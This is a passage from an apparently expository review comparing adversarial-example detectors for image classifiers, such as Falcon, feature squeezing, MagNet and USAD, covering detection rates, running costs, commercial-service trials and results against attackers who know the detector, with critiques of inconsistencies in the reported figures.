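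Even with rejection, robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved such a trade-off for two-class problems, whatever rule the classifier uses to decide when to abstain. Tramèr derives a similar result by applying the reduction to known limits on classifiers, but gives the wrong budget. If no accurate classifier can be robust at $\epsilon$, the reduction implies that no accurate detector can be robust at $2\epsilon$. Tramèr instead writes $\epsilon/2$, which would be a much stronger result.

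All these comparisons also depend on how heavily rejections are penalized. Tramèr's definition has no penalty for rejecting an altered input, even if the change is tiny and the classifier would have labelled the input correctly. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that this encourages detectors to reject many slightly altered inputs. They propose a penalty that is highest for the smallest changes and never rises as the changes grow. Under such a penalty, a detector that rejects every image with a little sensor noise would no longer count as robust.

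## How do the detectors compare in tests?

When the attacker ignored the detector, Falcon caught 93% of PGD examples on ImageNet and feature squeezing caught 60%. When the attacker knew how the detectors worked, Falcon caught 64% and feature squeezing 0.1%. All four figures are for a false-positive rate of 5% and come from Shen and colleagues, who designed Falcon.

### Eight detectors and ten attacks

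In February 2026, Shen and colleagues published a comparison of Falcon with seven other detectors. They used four sets of images: CIFAR-10, ImageNet with all 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1000), ten of those classes (ImageNet-10), and the faces of 100 people from CelebA. The main classifier was a ResNet-50. Some of the ten attacks, such as PGD and AutoAttack, use full knowledge of the classifier. Others use only its outputs, a substitute network, or both, and two add the same perturbation to every image. In this part of the study, none of the attacks was designed to evade a detector.

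These are the detection rates for AutoAttack, which was among the hardest attacks for most of the rivals:

| Detector | What it measures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1000 | CelebA | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Change in class scores after adding noise shaped to the image | 85.3% | 93.8% | 91.0% | 5% |
| BEYOND | Similarity between the image and altered copies of it, according to a second network | 74.4% | 68.8% | 66.5% | 5% |
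| CNet | Difference between the image and one generated from its predicted label | 72.2% | 69.6% | 75.0% | 5% |
| A2D | How hard it is to attack the image again | 69.4% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 5% |
| MagNet | Change after an autoencoder rebuilds the image | 42.9% | 57.3% | 58.8% | 5% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in class scores after simplifying the image | 4.7% | 55.5% | 45.5% | 5% |
| MIAED | Whether a second classifier gives a different label | 69.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 7.8–10.6% |
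| Random noise (RS) | Whether Gaussian noise changes the label | 67.3% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 10–24% |

Falcon had the highest detection rate for every attack on every dataset. Its lead over the next best detector ranged from about 2 percentage points, for CW on CIFAR-10, to about 25. For AutoAttack, BEYOND came second on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and CNet came second on the other two datasets. BEYOND's detection rate fell from 85.1% on ImageNet-10 to 68.8% on ImageNet-1000. Shen and colleagues think a second network has more difficulty matching the classifier when there are more classes. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged a slightly smaller share of AutoAttack examples than of clean images, so it did no better than guessing.

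The rates for MIAED and random noise are not directly comparable with the others. Both detectors only check whether a label changes, so they have no threshold to adjust, and they flag more clean images than the others do. Randomly ignoring half of the random-noise test's alarms would lower its false-positive rate on ImageNet-1000 from 10% to 5%, but it would also halve its detection rate, to 26%. Setting a threshold on the number of noisy copies whose label changes might work better.

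Falcon had some advantages in this comparison. Shen and colleagues ran its rivals at their default settings, which may not have suited these networks and images. But A2D had full access to the classifier, while Falcon received only labels and confidence scores.

One of Falcon's results also conflicts with another in the same paper. Falcon's score adds 1 if the label changes and at most 1 for the change in confidence, so an image whose label changes always scores at least as high as one whose label stays the same. When Shen and colleagues used the labels alone on ImageNet-1000, they flagged 5.28% of clean images and 88.7% of AutoAttack examples. To get down to 5% false positives, the full score must flag only images whose labels change, and not all of those. It therefore cannot catch more than 88.7% of the attacks, but the paper reports 93.8%. Unless different images or different noise in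 the two tests explain the gap, this main result is at least five points too high.

The default threshold of 0.5 doesn't resolve the conflict, because it flags every changed label and therefore at least 5.28% of clean images.

### When the detector has seen only some of the classes

An outside firm that protects a commercial service may not know all the classes the service can recognise. Shen and colleagues simulated this by training Falcon on ImageNet-10 and testing it on ImageNet-1000. They left out CNet and MIAED, which cannot handle classes absent from their training data. Detection rates for AutoAttack fell from 93.8% to 80.5% for Falcon, from 57.3% to 31.2% for MagNet, and from 55.5% to 20.2% for feature squeezing.

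The drop for feature squeezing is hard to explain. Shen and colleagues say the rivals rely on patterns learned from the training classes, but feature squeezing applies fixed simplifications and learns only a threshold. That threshold gave 5% false positives in both tests. The classifier and the attacked images were probably also the same, because the random-noise test had identical detection rates for seven of the ten attacks. An unreported change in the set-up may have caused the drop, so the size of Falcon's lead in this test is uncertain.

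In another test with AutoAttack, Falcon caught 84% of attacks on CIFAR-10 after training on ImageNet-1000, but only 59% on ImageNet-1000 after training on CIFAR-10. The small CIFAR-10 images contain less of the fine detail that Falcon uses to shape its noise.

### Running costs

Shen and colleagues also measured how long each detector took per image, both with a local ResNet-50 and with Baidu's image service. They did not report times for BEYOND or A2D. The query counts include the original classification.

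| Detector | Queries to the classifier | Local time | Time with Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 4 | 0.01 s | 2.8 s |
| MIAED | 1 | 0.15 s | 1.5 s |
| MagNet | 2 | 0.18 s | 1.4 s |
| Falcon | 2 | 0.20 s | 1.6 s |
| CNet | 1 | 0.22 s | 1.5 s |
| Random noise (RS) | about 1,000 | 4.0 s | 700 s |

Feature squeezing was the fastest detector locally but the second slowest with Baidu, where most of the time was spent sending images back and forth. The random-noise test took nearly 12 minutes per image, which is too slow for most services. The log-odds test also uses hundreds of noisy copies, but it needs the network's raw scores, so the owner would normally run it on the same machines as the classifier.

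A defender can sometimes use fewer noisy copies of each image with little loss in detection. Zhou and colleagues tested this with PCD, the noise-based part of their batch detector USAD. With batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, reducing the copies from 200 to 100 per image cut the running time from 0.64 to 0.37 seconds, and PCD still detected about half of the adversarial batches. With 50 copies, it detected only 35%.

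### A trial on six commercial services

Shen and colleagues then tested four detectors on the image-recognition services of Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. They took 100 ImageNet photographs from outside the 1,000 standard classes and made adversarial versions with four attacks that do not need access to the network. HSJA works from the service's answers, VNIFGSM from substitute networks, and Hybrid and DSA from both. These are average detection rates over the six services:

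| Attack | Falcon | Random noise | MagNet | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 90% | 73% | 58% | 46% |
| VNIFGSM | 89% | 70% | 31% | 26% |
| Hybrid | 86% | 68% | 28% | 21% |
| DSA | 85% | 64% | 11% | 9% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 11–15% | 5% | 5% |

Falcon's results for individual services ranged from 78% for DSA on Microsoft's Azure to 96% on Baidu. It outperformed the random-noise test by at least 13 percentage points in every case, while raising fewer false alarms.

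The false-positive rates are much less certain than they look. Five false alarms among 100 clean images are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6% to 11.3%, at 95% confidence. For a service that receives a million clean images a day, that range corresponds to about 16,000 to 113,000 daily false alarms. The detection rates are also uncertain, as 78 detections out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of 69% to 86%.

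Falcon, MagNet and feature squeezing also raised exactly five false alarms on each of the six services. With a threshold fixed in advance, the number would almost certainly have varied between services. Shen and colleagues probably set a separate threshold for each service, using the same 100 photographs. In that case, they chose the 5% rate, and it does not measure how often the detectors would flag new images. If they used the 95th smallest score as the threshold, the rate on new images would average 5.9%.

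Wan and Yang used far more clean images to test VoteAlign. They set its threshold on 50,000 of them, aiming for at most a 5% chance that the true false-positive rate would exceed 0.1%, and tested it on another 100,000. VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms, a rate of 0.027%, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.018% to 0.039%. For the attacks, they perturbed 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 3/255 and used a version of CLIP as the classifier.

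Wan and Yang's comparison is also limited, because they trained VoteAlign on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images but one rival, GeoLID, on only 256. The test images had appeared in earlier reports, and those results may have influenced later design choices. Wan and Yang used different classifiers, budgets and false-positive rates from Shen and colleagues, so the two comparisons do not show whether VoteAlign or Falcon is better.

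### Where the results disagree

Test results disagree most on feature squeezing. Its designers reported that it caught 100% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 5% false positives, and Roth and colleagues compared their log-odds test with those published results. When Shen and colleagues ran feature squeezing on the same dataset, it caught 5.55% of CW examples at a 5% false-positive rate.

The two results for PGD are much closer, at 55% and 46% on CIFAR-10, and 64% and 60% on ImageNet. The difference for CW could come from the classifier, which was a DenseNet in the original test and a ResNet-50 in the later one, or from the attack settings. Shen and colleagues may also have tested a different version of the detector, since they describe it as using operations such as JPEG compression, while the original reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths the image.

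The ranking also depends on the attack. In the originally published figures, feature squeezing did slightly better than the log-odds test on CW examples, where the log-odds test caught 91.6% at a 4.8% false-positive rate. On PGD examples, the log-odds test caught 99% and feature squeezing caught 55%. Roth and colleagues set the log-odds test's thresholds using PGD examples and expected better results on CW if they used $\ell_2$ attacks for this instead.

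Comparisons by researchers who aren't introducing their own detector can avoid some of these problems. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues tested eight published detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet, using attacks with and without access to the classifier. They described it as the first experimental comparison of its kind, released their testing code and set up a website where designers can add results. The review predates Falcon, USAD and VoteAlign by about five years, and the results for those three all come from their own designers.

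Batch detectors need separate comparisons because a detection rate for batches of 50 images is a poor guide to performance on single images. Zhou and colleagues compared USAD mainly with other batch tests, and the results depended heavily on the classifier. At a budget of 1/255, USAD missed many ImageNet batches with a ResNet-50 but detected nearly all batches of AutoAttack, BIM, CW and PGD examples with ViT-B-16, a vision transformer.

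USAD also worked against attacks that change only a few pixels and against attacks on video. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 65 attacked videos, treating 40 frames from each as a batch. USAD detected 81.5% of the videos and raised no false alarms on clean clips. The video test was narrow, because the videos showed only two activities, archery and applying eye make-up.

### Attackers who know the detector

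Shen and colleagues tested six of the eight detectors against informed PGD attackers, apparently on ImageNet-1000. The six did not include BEYOND, the strongest rival on many of the ordinary attacks. The table compares the results with those for ordinary PGD on the same dataset.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Informed PGD | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 93.10% | 64.35% | 5% |
| CNet | 84.10% | 47.85% | 5% |
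| MIAED | 72.76% | 10.05% | 10.56%, then 5% |
| MagNet | 66.20% | 1.26% | 5% |
| Feature squeezing | 59.80% | 0.14% | 5% |
| Random noise (RS) | 58.16% | 58.06% | about 10% |

Under the informed attack, feature squeezing and MagNet flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones. The paper lists MIAED's false-positive rate as 5% in this test, although it states elsewhere that this rate cannot be adjusted.

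The random-noise test caught almost exactly as many informed attacks as ordinary ones, probably because the informed attack was poorly suited to a detector that uses random noise, though the test may instead be unusually hard to evade. When Roth and colleagues evaluated their own noise test, they found that informed attackers could get past it considerably more often than ordinary ones.

Shen and colleagues tried three strategies against Falcon. The first hardly reduced detection. The other two, combined with PGD or CW, reduced it to between 60.5% and 70.8% on the four datasets, although the paper's text says it stayed above 64%. Attacks based on DSA, which can send only a limited number of queries, were less successful, and Falcon still caught 80% to 88% of those using the second strategy.

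Falcon's detection rate was even lower when it had seen only ten of the 1,000 classes, falling to about 52% against the strongest PGD and CW attacks. The paper also reports 67.84% for this setting, but at a 10% false-positive rate. It reports 51.93% at a 5% rate for what appears to be the same test, so 67.84% is not comparable with the 64.35% in the table.

The log-odds test also lost a large part of its advantage. These are Roth and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10:

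| Network | Ordinary PGD: detection rate | False-positive rate | Informed PGD: detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| CNN7 | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| CNN4 | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% | 4.1% |

On WideResNet, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.9% to 28.6%, even though the detector flagged over 20 times as many clean images. At the original false-positive rate of 0.2%, it would have missed more attacks. The CNN7 figures imply a robust accuracy of about 66%, which matches the value for this detector in Tramèr's plausibility check.

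Roth and colleagues also measured how often the detector's suggested correction restored the right label. Under the informed attack, correction raised WideResNet's accuracy from 2.8% to 56.0%. A WideResNet trained on adversarial examples had 55.2% accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack. Accuracy on clean images was higher with the log-odds test (91.7%) than with adversarial training (87.3%), so the test would be the better defence if no stronger attack on it existed.

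Roth and colleagues also compared the 71.4% for their log-odds test with a result for the dropout test by Feinman and colleagues, which caught only 2% of informed CW attacks on CIFAR-10. This comparison favours the log-odds test because Roth and colleagues attacked their own detector, while the dropout test was attacked by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had set out to break existing detectors.

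### Informed attacks on batches and on trained detectors

A batch detector can recover some of its power by waiting for more queries. Zhou and colleagues compared detection rates for different batch sizes on CIFAR-10, using an informed PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. VD is the part of USAD that measures the spread of the features.

| Detector | Ordinary, 10 queries | Informed, 10 queries | Informed, 20 queries | Informed, 50 queries |
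|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Of USAD's two parts, VD did better than PCD against ordinary PGD, but under the informed attack it detected fewer batches than PCD at every batch size. An operator who had chosen VD alone because it was faster and did equally well in ordinary tests would have been poorly protected against this attack.

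In a second test, with an informed CW attack and batches of 50, USAD detected 44.8% of batches and PCD 41.5%. These rates may differ from those in the PGD test because the CW attack made smaller changes. It changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.072, while a PGD attack that uses its whole budget of 4/255 changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.87.

PFD, which checks images one at a time, caught none of the informed CW examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that USAD is much more robust, but the comparison favors USAD, which could combine evidence from 50 adversarial images per decision. An attacker who needs only one success could send a single adversarial image among many harmless ones, and USAD was much weaker on mixed batches even against ordinary attacks.

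Training a detector on informed attacks does not necessarily make it hard to evade. The second network that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained this way caught 38.83% of informed PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and had similar detection rates under two other informed attacks with a maximum-norm budget. It did best on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. When they removed the "signatures" meant to guide the training, the AUC under informed attack went up, so the method's distinctive component did not improve its resistance in this comparison.

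A detector can also work alongside a classifier trained on adversarial examples. *A Few Large Shifts* reports an informed attack on such a pair, in which the classifier labelled 55.9% of images correctly and the detector caught 73.0% of attacks. If the two had failed independently, 11.9% of the images would have got past both, but 16.9% did, because the two tended to fail on the same images. With two less robust classifiers, fewer images got past both than independence would predict. Separate results for a classifier and a detector therefore don't show how well they protect a system together.

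### Why a designer's own test gives an upper estimate

A detector's worst-case detection rate is its lowest rate against any attack within the budget. If $D(a)$ is the detection rate against attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all permitted attacks, then

$$D_{\text{worst}} = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} D(a) \le D(a_{\text{tested}}).$$

Apart from sampling error, any test therefore gives a detection rate at least as high as the worst case, and testing another attack can only lower the estimate. On ImageNet-1000, Falcon caught 92.5% of PGD attacks that used the first informed strategy, but 60.5% of those that used the second. If Shen and colleagues had stopped after the first, Falcon would have seemed almost unaffected by an attacker who knew about it. A fourth strategy might lower the figure further.

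Finding a strong attack is a research problem in its own right, and a detector's designers have less reason to keep looking for one once their detector appears to withstand attacks. An attack can also fail because of technical problems that someone with more experience could fix. Tramèr notes that independent re-evaluations have defeated many published detectors, and thinks that designers who did test informed attackers probably did not make the attacks strong enough to approach the worst case.

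An informed attack must fool the classifier as well as the detector, so the detection rate alone does not fully describe its success. If an attack changes the label of half the images and the detector misses 40% of those, the attacker succeeds on only 20% of attempts. An attack that changes every label and is missed 30% of the time is more dangerous, because it succeeds on 30% of attempts. Roth and colleagues report both the detection rate and the effect on the classifier, and their informed attack still reduced WideResNet's accuracy to 2.8% without the defence. Shen and colleagues list success rates for the ordinary attacks, from 70% to 100%, but not for the informed ones.

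The code for Falcon, USAD and the log-odds test is public, so other researchers can try stronger attacks without having to rebuild the detectors.
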